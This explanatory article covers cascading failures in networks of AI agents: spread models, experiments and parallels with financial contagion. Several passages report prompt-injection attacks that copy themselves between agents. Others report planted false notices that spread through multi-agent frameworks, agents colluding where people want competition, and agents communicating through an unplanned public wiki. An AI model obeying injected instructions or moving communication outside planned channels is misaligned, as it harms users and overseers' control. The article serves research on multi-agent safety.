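# Network effects and cascading failures among AI agents

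## What the 2025 report says about networks of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts over several steps using tools, such as a web browser or a company's database, instead of just answering single questions. Agents form a network when they exchange messages, hand each other work or write to the same files, and this network can fail in ways that no agent would alone. One agent's mistake can spread to others that rely on its work. Many agents can also make the same mistake at once because they run on the same model. Some AI safety researchers call both problems "network effects".

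That usage follows *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report published on 19 February 2025 by the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation involving AI. The report's 44 authors come from universities, non-profits and AI companies, and not all of them endorse every claim in it. It describes three ways a group of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents get in each other's way despite having the same goal. In conflict, agents with different goals miss an outcome that would leave some of them better off and none worse off. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for instance on prices.

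The report lists seven risk factors for these failures, including network effects. The other six are information asymmetries (one agent has information that another lacks), selection pressures (training and competition favour bad behaviour), destabilising dynamics (agents that adapt to each other set off feedback loops), problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (a group has goals or abilities that no member has) and multi-agent security.

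### Nodes, links and cascades

Suppose a company uses four agents to buy supplies. The first reads invoices, the second compares them with orders, the third pays and the fourth updates the budget. Each agent is a node, and each channel between two agents is a link. The pattern of links is called the topology, which in this case is a chain. Now suppose the first agent misreads 1,200 euros as 12,000. The second agent will stop the error if it looks up the original order. If it accepts the figure instead, the third agent overpays and the fourth cuts spending elsewhere to compensate. When one node's failure causes others to fail, and those cause further failures, the process is called a cascade.

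Errors spread differently in other topologies. In a star, one coordinating agent, the hub, is linked to all the others, so its mistakes can reach every agent in one step, while another agent's mistakes can spread only through the hub. In a mesh, every agent is linked to every other, so any agent's error has a direct path to all the rest, although each agent also has more sources to compare. A mesh of n agents has n(n−1)/2 links, which is 6 for four agents and 780 for forty.

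Hammond and colleagues use "network effects" to mean behaviour of the whole network that arises from the properties of its nodes and links and from how these fit together. Economists use the term for an increase in value, such as a telephone becoming more useful as more people own one.

### The argument in steps

Hammond and colleagues do not lay out their case as premises and a conclusion, but it goes into that form without much force:

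1. AI agents are taking over places in networks that people used to hold, in business communication, trading, energy and logistics.
2. The networks will become larger, because copying software is cheap; faster, because agents transmit information and act more quickly than people; and denser, because a general-purpose agent can deal with many kinds of partner.
3. A system can behave differently inside a network than it does alone, and a small change in a few nodes or links can shift the behaviour of the whole.
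4. Developers test agents one at a time.

So a set of agents can each pass their tests, each work as intended, and still cause harm together.

The conclusion depends mainly on the third premise. If it holds, the conclusion is possible even in a small, slow network, and the first two premises affect only how often harm happens and how bad it gets. The third premise also has the best evidence. The 2025 report cites power blackouts, flash crashes in financial markets, the collapse of ecosystems and political unrest, along with a few experiments on language models, including one of its own. This evidence is enough to support a claim about what can happen, but not about how often.

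The first two premises are mostly forecasts, and the report words them that way. Software can already be copied at low cost. The premise about density is the least well supported, because it relies on agents' growing ability to use other programs' interfaces, which doesn't show that they are already connected. In early 2025, the report described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare, with examples from asset trading and from systems that recommend actions to military commanders.

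The fourth premise described practice at the time, but it is now slightly out of date. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) name "multi-agent stability" as one of ten principles for managing agents, and they list adversarial testing of several agents together among the research priorities. They add that practices for multi-agent systems are still being researched. They also report that the deployment of agents rose sharply during 2025 and kept rising into 2026.

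Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups about the systems they run for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. As of mid-2026, most organisations had several agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception was coding tools, in which one agent starts others to work on parts of a task in parallel. Some customer-facing systems also pass a query from a routing agent to a specialist agent. This is usually a single hand-off with the full context attached, and often only one agent is active at a time, which leaves little room for a cascade.

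Reid and colleagues agree with the 2025 report that a failure can spread through a system faster than a person can intervene. How densely agents are connected depends on what counts as a link. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another, so office agents are already linked through shared documents, calendars and code, whether or not anyone intended it. Consumers' own agents have also begun to appear as "users" of companies' services. These accidental links probably matter more to the argument than the designed ones, because nobody tests the networks they form.

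### Three instances, and some untidy borders

Hammond and colleagues give three instances of network effects. In error propagation, information, instructions or goals become distorted as agents pass them on, either by accident or because an attacker planted the error. In network rewiring, the links in the network change, for example when agents start dealing with other agents rather than people. The third is homogeneity with correlated failures, in which agents built on a few similar models share weaknesses and can fail together, even if they never communicate.

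The 2025 report says that its risk factors are not mutually exclusive, and network effects overlap with other factors. Phase transitions, abrupt changes in a whole system when some quantity crosses a threshold, appear under both network effects and destabilising dynamics. The trigger under network effects is a gradual change in the network's links, while triggers under destabilising dynamics can include the arrival of new agents or a change in how agents learn. Multi-agent security has its own entry for "cascading security failures", which refers back to the section on networks and relies on the same experiments with attacks that spread between agents.

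Three of the thirteen case studies in the report's table are labelled "network effects", and each has a second label too: information asymmetries for a test in which a model repeatedly rewrote news articles, security for the spreading attacks, and destabilising dynamics for the 2010 stock market flash crash. None of the three is classed as miscoordination, conflict or collusion, because those failure modes depend on what agents' objectives are and whether they ought to cooperate. The agent that misread the invoice, by contrast, had the right goal but got a number wrong. Hammond and colleagues allow for risks of this kind, which come from incompetence or vulnerability. Giving every agent good goals would therefore leave much of the risk from network effects in place.

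### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow reasoned the same way in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some systems will produce disasters that nobody planned for, however careful their staff. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways that operators have to infer because they cannot observe them directly. They are also tightly coupled, which in Perrow's words means that "there is no slack or buffer or give between two items". The paying agent in the example above lacks the slack that a clerk provides by paying invoices only on Fridays.

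*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) applied normal accident theory to AI. Machine-learning systems are opaque, so errors are hard to notice and trace. Systems that run at high speed inside large networks are also tightly coupled, so errors are hard to stop in time. Adding safety devices can make things worse, because each device can fail unnoticed and can lead operators to trust the system too much. Maas allowed exceptions where a human organisation acts slowly on a program's output, as a court does with a risk score, because people then have time to catch mistakes. People lose that time when agents act directly on each other's output, so the argument is stronger now than it was in 2018.

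*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) gives a pessimistic view of whether such accidents can be avoided. It argues that an organisation cannot be both centralised and decentralised, so any large one will keep some of the properties that lead to normal accidents. Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives a more hopeful view. It points out that Perrow attributed some well-known disasters to serious management failures, and that some hazardous industries, such as electricity supply, have strong safety records. Perrow's theory gives a reason to worry about fast, dense networks of agents, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate the risk.

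### The Italian blackout

Research on power grids does include calculations, but for a simpler kind of network. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Sergey Buldyrev and others, alongside Maas, for the claim that errors acceptable in isolation could compound in a network. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo et al., 2010), which Buldyrev co-wrote, reviews that work.

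The example is the blackout that hit Italy on 28 September 2003. The model has two networks, one of power stations and one of communication servers. The stations need the servers to control them, and the servers need electricity from the stations. A node keeps working only if its partner in the other network works and it still belongs to the largest connected cluster of its own network. When one station fails, four servers lose power, and three more lose their connection to the main cluster. The stations that depend on these servers shut down, which cuts off further stations, and the failures continue until more than half the system is dark. The simulation uses the real map, but the researchers assumed that each server depended on the nearest station, so it shows only how the blackout could have spread.

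The general result concerns random networks in which each node has k links on average. If nodes are removed at random and p is the fraction that remains, a single network keeps a large cluster as long as p is above 1/k, and the cluster shrinks smoothly to nothing as p approaches that value. When two such networks depend on each other node for node, the threshold rises to about 2.4554/k. With four links per node, a single network keeps a large cluster until 75% of its nodes have been removed, while the pair collapses at about 39%. The pair's collapse is also an abrupt phase transition, in which a sizeable working cluster disappears as p falls just below the threshold. When the researchers made only 10% of nodes depend on the other network, the collapse became gradual again; at 80% it was abrupt.

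A slightly larger initial loss changes the state of the whole system, which is about as strong as support for the third premise gets without evidence from agents. The model fits the second premise less well, because the number of links, k, is in the denominator, so denser networks are harder to break. The damage in the model comes from dependence between the two networks, while links within each network help limit it. *Multilayer Network Science* (2024) describes a related result, in which connecting one network to another reduces the damage from a cascade, but only up to a certain level of interconnection.

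The opposite may be true of AI agents, because a failed agent can keep sending plausible messages, whereas a failed power station stops operating. Each extra link then gives the error another route to spread. Whether density protects or endangers a network of agents therefore depends on how the agents fail, so the question can't be settled with blackout models.

### What the authors left out, and the 2026 assessment

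The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in *New Report*, the summary published with the report, that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Hammond and colleagues also write that they almost entirely neglect the benefits of multi-agent systems, which they say include greater robustness. This is a large omission for network effects, because robustness is what is in dispute. A second agent can repeat the first one's error or catch it. Studying only the repeated errors can show how harm arises, but not whether a network is on balance safer or more dangerous than a single agent doing the same job.

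*International AI Safety Report 2026*, the broadest official assessment so far, is more reserved. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. They discuss interactions between agents under reliability, in the chapter on malfunctions. Their example is a literature review in which a lead agent divides the question among specialised agents. They write that this saves time, but that errors can pass from agent to agent, and agents that share a base model or tools may fail together. Evidence of such failures in deployed systems remains limited, they add, and it is unclear how far older research on multi-agent software applies to agents built on language models. The only multi-agent entry in their table of documented reliability problems is a failure to manage shared resources, which is a conflict of incentives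 rather than a cascade.

Neither report establishes the conditions under which agents that use each other's output amplify or dampen errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists this as an open problem.

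## How an error or a compromise spreads from agent to agent

What happens at each link determines whether a network amplifies or dampens an error. In the invoice example, the first agent writes "12,000 euros" in a message, which becomes part of the second agent's context, the text its model works from. The second agent relies on the figure to approve the invoice and passes its approval on. The third agent now has two messages that agree, but both rest on the same misreading.

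The error could have stopped at any of these points. Adoption is the hardest to measure, because an agent can repeat a claim in order to reject it, or rely on a claim without repeating it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts a falsehood as adopted if the agent's output implies it or would no longer hold without it. A compromise spreads through the same steps, except that the text is an attacker's instruction and the agent obeys it.

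Agents can spread an error through what they publish as well as through direct messages. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes agents that accept a false claim, remember it and republish it where other agents will find it. The copies then look like evidence and can sustain the belief after whoever invented it has withdrawn.

### A model of the spread

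Xie and colleagues describe this process with a model of the kind used for epidemics. Let s be the probability that an agent holds the error in a given round. β is the chance that a message from a holder makes the receiver adopt the error, and δ is the chance that a holder drops it during a round, for example by checking a source or forgetting the claim. The probability in the next round is then

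(1 − δ)s + (1 − s)f

where f is the chance that at least one incoming message succeeds. The model treats each message as an independent attempt, so f is one minus the chance that they all fail. With β = 0.05, an agent that hears from two certain holders has f = 1 − 0.95², or about 10%.

While few agents hold the error, the number that do is multiplied by roughly 1 − δ + βρ(A) each round. A is the table of which agents send to which, and its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly the links reinforce one another. If every agent hears from k others, ρ(A) is k. The error spreads when βρ(A) is greater than δ and dies out when it is smaller.

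If β = 0.05 and δ = 0.3, ρ(A) has to exceed 6 for the error to grow. In a full mesh of n agents, ρ(A) = n − 1, so the error grows once the mesh has at least 8 agents. With 5 agents the factor is 0.9, and the number of holders shrinks by 10% per round. With 10 agents it is 1.15, which would quadruple the number of holders in ten rounds if enough agents were left to convert.

A star with links in both directions is much safer. The hub can pass an error to n − 1 agents, but each of those can pass it only back to the hub. Two steps therefore multiply the error's reach by n − 1, or by ρ(A) = √(n − 1) per step. The error grows only if the star has at least 38 agents. The agents are equally careful in all of these networks, so testing one agent alone couldn't show which network is in danger.

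### How well the model holds up

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful. An agent that has rejected a claim once will probably reject it again, so repeated messages may raise the chance of acceptance less than the formula implies. They may also raise it more, if the agent takes repetition as confirmation.

One-way chains are a bigger problem for the condition. No agent in such a chain ever hears back from an agent it has influenced, so ρ(A) = 0 and the condition implies that an error can't grow, however high β is. But the error can still reach the end of the chain in a single pass. If β is 0.92, it gets through all four links of a five-agent chain at the first attempt about 72% of the time. The condition doesn't cover this because it describes growth over many rounds, which requires loops.

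Xie and colleagues don't discuss this case, and the way they fit the model hides it, because they start every agent in the model at the average level observed after the first round instead of placing the error in the first agent. They do call the condition a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

The researchers estimated β and δ by giving one of five agents a random codeword and counting how many agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each topology.

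| Topology | β | δ | Agents repeating the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Full mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The fitted curves follow the data closely, typically missing by 3 to 7 percentage points. On logs of simulated attacks, where the spreading text had real content, they typically miss by about 17 points.

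The values of δ are close to zero, which isn't surprising, because a meaningless codeword gives an agent nothing to correct. Even in the other fits, δ never exceeds 0.10. The star and the mesh were therefore far above the threshold. The experiment shows how quickly agents copy text, but it doesn't test whether the threshold is in the right place. The chain ended at 92% even though the condition ruled out growth.

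If β depended only on the agents, it should be about the same in every topology, but it was 0.67 in the star and 0.37 in the mesh. One possible reason is that an agent in a mesh reads four other agents and gives each less weight. This difference in β makes βρ(A) nearly equal in the two networks, at 1.34 for the star and 1.48 for the mesh. The lower β in meshes may also help to explain a result in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), which tested networks under attack. False claims spread least in rings, more in full meshes and most in networks dominated by a few hubs. The condition alone would put the full mesh first, since no other network of the same size has a higher ρ(A).

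Xie and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on six popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems, with three or four agents in each. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions. Every agent came to rely on it in five of the frameworks, and 89% did in the sixth, even though some of the teams included a reviewer. In the two star-shaped frameworks, a notice planted in the hub reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

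These figures probably overstate the danger from ordinary mistakes, because an agent has good reason to trust its own instructions. When the researchers put a plain false claim in an ordinary message instead, it almost never reached the final output, except in one setting where it did in 46.7% of runs. When they made the claim look authoritative, it reached the final output in at least three quarters of runs in five of the six frameworks. So β depends heavily on how a claim is presented, and a single value for a whole network doesn't capture that variation.

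The paper also argues that errors become harder to reverse as later work builds on them. This is plausible, but the paper's measure doesn't show it. The measure is the number of rounds of polluted output before a correction, which rose from 1.0 when the correction came at step 2 to 3.9 when it came at step 6. That number would rise even if late corrections worked as well as early ones.

### Network rewiring

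In the model, network rewiring, where the links change but the agents stay the same, can turn an error that dies out into one that grows. Suppose 40 agents each exchange messages with 4 others. With the β and δ of the worked example, an error dies out. If the agents come to prefer other AI systems as partners because those systems reply faster or cost less, and each agent now exchanges messages with 8 others, the same error grows. A single hub can have the same effect. One agent with two-way links to 37 others raises ρ(A) above 6, whatever the rest of the network looks like.

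Hammond and colleagues add that a developer could do this by accident, with an update that connects a vast number of agents at once. In 2025, they had limited evidence that agents will seek each other out. One example was an online forum where bots meant to enrich the discussion talked to each other instead.

*Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) offers some experimental evidence that an agent's position in a network affects how far its errors spread. Agents built on Gemini-3.5-Flash chose their own links, and those that already had many links attracted more. The researchers then fixed the links and tracked false claims through the network. Claims from central agents spread faster and further, while those from agents at the edge often stayed there. The same structure can help when the central agents are the reliable ones, because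 true information also spreads well from them.

However, adding links doesn't always increase spread. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, compare two assumptions. If every link carries a fixed amount of exposure, each added link helps the error spread. If every sender divides a fixed budget among its recipients, the threshold is the same for every topology, because doubling the recipients halves the influence on each. Software can easily copy a message to any number of recipients, which favours the first assumption. But the low β in Xie and colleagues' mesh suggests some dilution at the receiving end.

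Niu and colleagues' simulations also suggest that the change may be gradual in a small network. They simulated 32 agents with fixed exposure per link and counted an outbreak whenever at least seven adopted the error. As they added links, the growth measure rose from 0.64 to 1.20, passing the threshold of 1. The chance of an outbreak rose from 4.6% to 19.6%, so most errors still didn't cause one.

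### Errors that build up along a chain

Besides spreading an existing falsehood, agents can add a new error each time they pass something on. Hammond and colleagues tested this in a small experiment. They had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 BuzzFeed news articles in different styles, such as humorous or for teenagers. GPT-4 had written ten factual questions about each original. After every rewrite, GPT-3.5 tried to answer them from the new version, and GPT-4 marked the answers. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers per step.

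The rewrites lose information, but it isn't clear how often they introduce falsehoods. A humorous rewrite that leaves out a date will fail a question about that date even if it contains no false statement. The agents also work in a chain, each rewriting the previous version with nothing to check it against, whereas an agent in a dense network would have other sources to compare. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the rate of loss is weak evidence about current models.

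*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend with newer models and a different setup. The researchers ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original prompt and everything the earlier agents had written. The researchers split the answers into single claims and scored each from 0 to 1, with higher scores for weaker support. In three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last.

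Some of that fall comes from changing models. The averages show that GPT-5.3 always went first in these runs and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, the model with the best score, always went third. In separate runs that ended with GPT-5.3, the final score was about 0.33, well below the 0.42 that GPT-5.3 averaged when it went first, so later agents do seem to remove errors.

The agents also remove things other than errors. Between one agent and the next, 35.2% of the tracked claims were corrected, 19.4% were weakened, 21.3% survived as errors and 7.3% got worse. Another 11.4% disappeared, and 3.8% were true claims that the next agent damaged or cut unnecessarily. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the chain. An agent can lower its error score by saying less, which also makes the BuzzFeed result hard to interpret.

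The 35.2% is much closer to the 0.3 in the worked example than to the near-zero values that Xie and colleagues fitted, though it is not quite the same quantity as δ because it describes a hand-off to a different agent. Agents correct many errors when they have the original question and the job of improving an answer, but almost none when they only pass text along.

### Whether the rest of the network absorbs an error

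Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how much a planted error lowers the accuracy of the final answer. They ran the same questions with and without the error, using three Qwen models in six arrangements of agents. Accuracy fell by an average of about 2 to 4 percentage points when the error entered through a single agent, and by 16 to 27 points when all the agents received it in their shared input.

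So the other agents absorbed most isolated errors, which fits the near-zero result for plain false claims in Xie and colleagues' experiment. The large losses came from a falsehood that reached every agent at once, and that kind of failure can happen without spreading from agent to agent.

The study also bears on the claim that systems behave differently in a network than they do alone. Yu and colleagues measured how strongly each agent's output changed when its input changed, then combined these responses along the links to predict the effect on the final answer. Their predicted ranking of which setups would be most affected had a correlation of about 0.84 with the measured ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the individual agents. The network's behaviour was thus fairly predictable from its parts if the researchers also knew how those parts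 were connected. The size of the effect was harder to predict. The average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly smaller than the simpler method's. It is not yet known whether the approach works for other model families or for networks whose links change while they run.

Agents correct errors and spread them over the same links, so a designer can't remove only the harmful links. Niu and colleagues calculate the effect for 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time. If their answers are independent, an agent needs to hear from 16 others before a majority vote is right 90% of the time. Suppose an agent with an error exposes each neighbour to it 0.12 times on average before being corrected. If an exposed agent adopts the error one time in three, networks with 16 to 24 neighbours per agent reach 90% accuracy and keep errors from spreading to more and more agents. If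 it adopts the error two times in three, errors already spread this way at 13 neighbours, so no network does both.

The numbers are only illustrative, and the assumption that agents answer independently is optimistic, because agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If their answers were correlated, an agent would need more neighbours to reach the same accuracy, or might never reach it, and the safe range would shrink.

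In a test with a real model, Niu and colleagues connected six copies of grok-4.3 and planted a false report in one. On average, 0.667 neighbours adopted it when that agent had two neighbours, 1.333 when it had four and 1.667 when it had five, which is a third each time. But the researchers told every agent how reliable each source was, and the model followed those ratings in all 420 decisions. Two of the six agents had a private source rated below the false report, so the experiment's design determined the one-third share. The experiment confirms that more links expose more agents, but it doesn't show how easily agents believe each other without reliability scores.

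### Compromised agents, in simulations and outside them

Deliberate attacks have produced the most dramatic results, including three experiments from 2024 that Hammond and colleagues describe. Gu and colleagues found that compromising a single agent could compromise a network of up to a million. The number of steps this took grew only logarithmically with the network's size, so a network ten times as large needed only a fixed number of extra steps. Ju and colleagues found that false knowledge planted in one agent persisted and spread through group chats. Lee and Tiwari found that compromised agents passed an attacker's instructions on to others using text alone.

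These experiments used models that are now old, but the weakness persists. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its internal testing system had found malicious instructions that copied themselves between agents in simulated environments (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation.

Very little has been documented about how errors or compromises spread between deployed agents. The closest case comes from a September 2026 Reuters story, retold in 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), about OpenAI agents that left notes for one another on a public wiki. It shows that agents can find a channel nobody planned for them, but it isn't a documented cascade of failures.

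There may be few cases just because companies rarely connect their agents on purpose, as Reid and colleagues found. Cascades could also be happening unnoticed. A company that overpays an invoice will probably record a wrong amount, and it would learn that the mistake had passed through three agents only if it kept and read the messages between them.

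## The comparison with financial contagion and the risk of shared models

Few cascades among deployed agents are on record, so the argument relies on other systems that have failed in this way. Financial markets are among the closest to networks of software. Hammond and colleagues discuss markets only briefly, in a case study of the 2010 flash crash and in suggesting some remedies that markets already use. They also cite a 2014 paper by Matthew Elliott and others as a source on flash crashes, but it models companies that own each other's shares and lose value when one of them goes bankrupt.

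### The 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US shares lost roughly $1 trillion in about 15 minutes, then recovered most of it almost as quickly. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down about 9%. US regulators traced the fall to a fund that used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion, on a day when investors were already nervous. The program based its selling speed on how much others were trading, and ignored the price. High-frequency traders, whose algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and resold them to each other. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. This extra trading made the fund's program sell faster. Prices began to recover after the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds.

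Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues concluded from trading records that high-frequency algorithms made the crash worse but didn't cause it. This doesn't rule out software as a cause, since the fund's selling program was also an algorithm. The crash supports the claim that programs can cause harm together even when each works as intended. But these programs affected each other through the market price, which all of them could see, rather than by passing false information along a chain.

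### How bank failures spread

Loans between banks are closer to the links between agents. Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, simulate 1,000 banks that lend to each other at random. Each bank has assets of 100, including 20 that it has lent in equal parts to j other banks. Its capital is 4, which means it can lose 4 before it owes more than it owns. If one borrower defaults and repays nothing, the bank loses 20/j. This is more than 4 when j is below 5, so a bank with four borrowers can't survive one default. With ten borrowers, each default costs 2, so the third makes the bank insolvent.

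Links between banks protect them by splitting losses, but also give failures more routes to spread. In simulations, Gai and Kapadia made one randomly chosen bank fail and counted how often more than 5% of the system failed. The risk peaked at about 80%, when banks had three or four borrowers on average. With more than eight, contagion broke out at most five times in 1,000 runs, but every bank failed each time. A well-connected bank can survive one default, but once many banks have failed, it has probably lent to several of them. Gai and Kapadia call such systems "robust-yet-fragile" and warn that having survived large shocks doesn't mean a system will survive future ones.

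Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) prove in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* that the safest pattern of loans between banks depends on the size of the shock. In their model, each bank pays depositors and other outside creditors first and has some money to spare. They compare a ring, in which each bank owes everything to one other bank, with a complete network, in which each bank owes every other bank the same amount. If the shock is smaller than the spare money of all the banks combined, the ring is the least stable network and the complete network is the most stable. If the shock is larger, both are the least stable, and networks made of weakly connected groups are safer. Both results require the banks to owe each other enough for losses to spread.

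Applying these rules to ten banks that each have 3 to spare puts the threshold at 30:

| Network of ten banks | Failures after a shock of 25 to one bank | Failures after a shock of 35 to one bank |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 8 | 10 |
| Complete network | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate complete groups of five | 5 | 5 |

In the complete network, a bank hit by a shock of 25 absorbs 3 and passes on 22. Its nine creditors lose about 2.4 each, which they can absorb. A shock of 35 leaves each creditor with a loss of about 3.6, so they all fail. In the ring, the whole 22 from the smaller shock falls on a single creditor, which absorbs 3 and passes on 19, and the failures continue until the loss is small enough for one bank to absorb. When the banks are split into two separate groups, five fail under either shock, because the loss can't reach the other group and outside creditors bear the rest.

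### Losses are divided, but errors are copied

Banks are protected when a loss is divided among many lenders, and the analogy with agents is weakest on this point. This is an inference from how the models work, not an experimental result. If an agent sends a wrong figure to ten others, each receives the whole figure, not a tenth of it. The equivalent in Gai and Kapadia's model would be to give every loan a fixed size. If each loan is 5 and a lender's capital is 4, a single default ruins the lender, however many other loans it has made, and extra links only add routes for failure. Gai and Kapadia consider a more extreme case, in which total lending grows faster than the number of links, and conclude that more connections then always increase the risk. They found that case implausible for banks.

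A copied error is more like a fall in market prices than a loss on loans. When a failing bank sells assets quickly, their price drops for everyone who holds them, and having more holders does not reduce each one's loss. In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), Haldane and May call this channel "almost surely more important" than losses on loans. They point out that it gets stronger as more banks fail, while a loan loss weakens as creditors share it.

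Linked agents can check each other's claims instead of sharing losses. An agent that accepts a claim only when most of its ten sources agree can tolerate a few bad sources, much as a bank with ten borrowers can tolerate a default. A network of such agents might also be robust yet fragile. Errors would rarely spread, but an error that reached enough agents would look like a consensus and convince the rest. The agent-to-agent threshold described earlier doesn't account for this because it treats every message as a separate chance to spread the error. Gai and Kapadia contrast their model with epidemic models in the same way, since in those models a person's risk of catching a disease from one neighbour doesn't depend on the health of the others.

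Agents also recover differently from banks. An operator can halt an agent and restore an earlier version, which is much harder to do with a bank. But Nagaraj and Lee, two economists in the US Federal Reserve system, point out in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) that a bank's capital can cover any loss of money, whichever loan it comes from, whereas the safeguards around an agent aren't interchangeable. Extra hours of human review can't reverse a payment already sent, and no reserve can make leaked data secret again. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention works against irreversible harm. This follows partly from their assumption that review can't intercept an irreversible action, which would be false for an agent that needs a person's approval before each payment.

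Links between AI agents are also harder to see than links between banks. Gai and Kapadia wrote that policymakers had little information about the true connections between banks, even though banks keep accounts of what they owe. There is no equivalent record showing that two agents rely on the same document.

### Agents that fail together

Banks can fail together even if there are no links between them. Haldane and May give an example with N banks and N unrelated kinds of asset, where each asset has a small probability ε of falling far enough to ruin a bank that holds nothing else. If each bank holds a different asset, the probability that they all fail is ε^N. If every bank holds an equal mix of all the assets, the banks are identical, so they all fail at once, with probability (Nε)^N/N!.

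With five banks and ε = 1%, mixing the assets cuts each bank's risk of failure from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 384 million. But it makes the failure of all five banks 26 times more likely, raising the chance from 1 in 10 billion to the same 1 in 384 million.

Agents that share a model don't get the first half of that bargain, because using the same model as everyone else doesn't spread an agent's risk. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1% chance of failing, and that an agent fails only when its model does:

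| What the agents run on | Average number of failures | Chance that 20 or more fail | Chance that all 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unrelated models | 1 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| Five unrelated models, 20 agents on each | 1 | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| One shared model | 1 | 1% | 1% |

The average is the same in every row, so testing agents one at a time would show no difference. Moving from one model to five makes a total failure almost impossible, but it makes a failure of 20 agents about five times as likely as any failure was with one model. The change is worthwhile if the other 80 agents can carry on, but not if the agents form a chain that needs all five models, because the chain would then break 4.9% of the time instead of 1%.

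Nagaraj and Lee prove that adding more agents doesn't reduce the average loss in the worst cases if the agents share a model. In an example with one shared model, an average of 20% of agents fail in the worst 5% of cases, whether there are 100 agents or a million. If the agents failed independently, this figure would drop towards 1% as their number grew.

Different models also make some of the same mistakes, so five models offer less protection than the table suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, estimates how many independent decision-makers a large population of AI financial advisers amounts to:

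1 / [(1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)]

In September 2026, one provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use, which puts the chance that two randomly chosen agents use the same provider (H) at 0.66. The share of the variation in models' views that all providers have in common (ρ) is 0.48, a figure taken from an earlier study of language models trading. If the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from each client's own circumstances (h) is assumed to be 0.4, any number of agents counts as about 2.0 independent investors. Spreading the clients evenly over an unlimited number of providers would raise this only to 3.5.

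### How alike copies of a model behave

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the AI company's experiments with groups of agents built on its own Claude models. In one, 30 agents came online at the same time to build a game, and 18 of them chose the same name for a code branch, "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

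Those coincidences were harmless, but the same tendency caused a failure when agents had to share a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. The queue failed because the agents all chose a tactic that could work only if few others used it, not because one agent misled another.

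Agents that can communicate don't always make different choices. Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive and let them talk to each other. Over half built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects hit similar problems. But when 45 agents on the same model used a shared forum while searching for security flaws, they learned to specialise in different kinds of flaw. Anthropic doesn't report how groups of mixed models did on these tasks, so it is unclear how much of the similarity came from the model rather than from identical instructions. The company expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude.

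Anthropic also tested whether groups of four agents could avoid a false consensus. The agents chose between two options, for example in hiring. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups using the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time, so most groups had the information they needed but either didn't share it or didn't act on it.

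In a related test, one agent had four sources, one of which sometimes lied. Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Cross-checking therefore protects some networks much better than others, and agreement between agents running on a weaker model is poor evidence that they are right.

### A simulated market run by AI advisers

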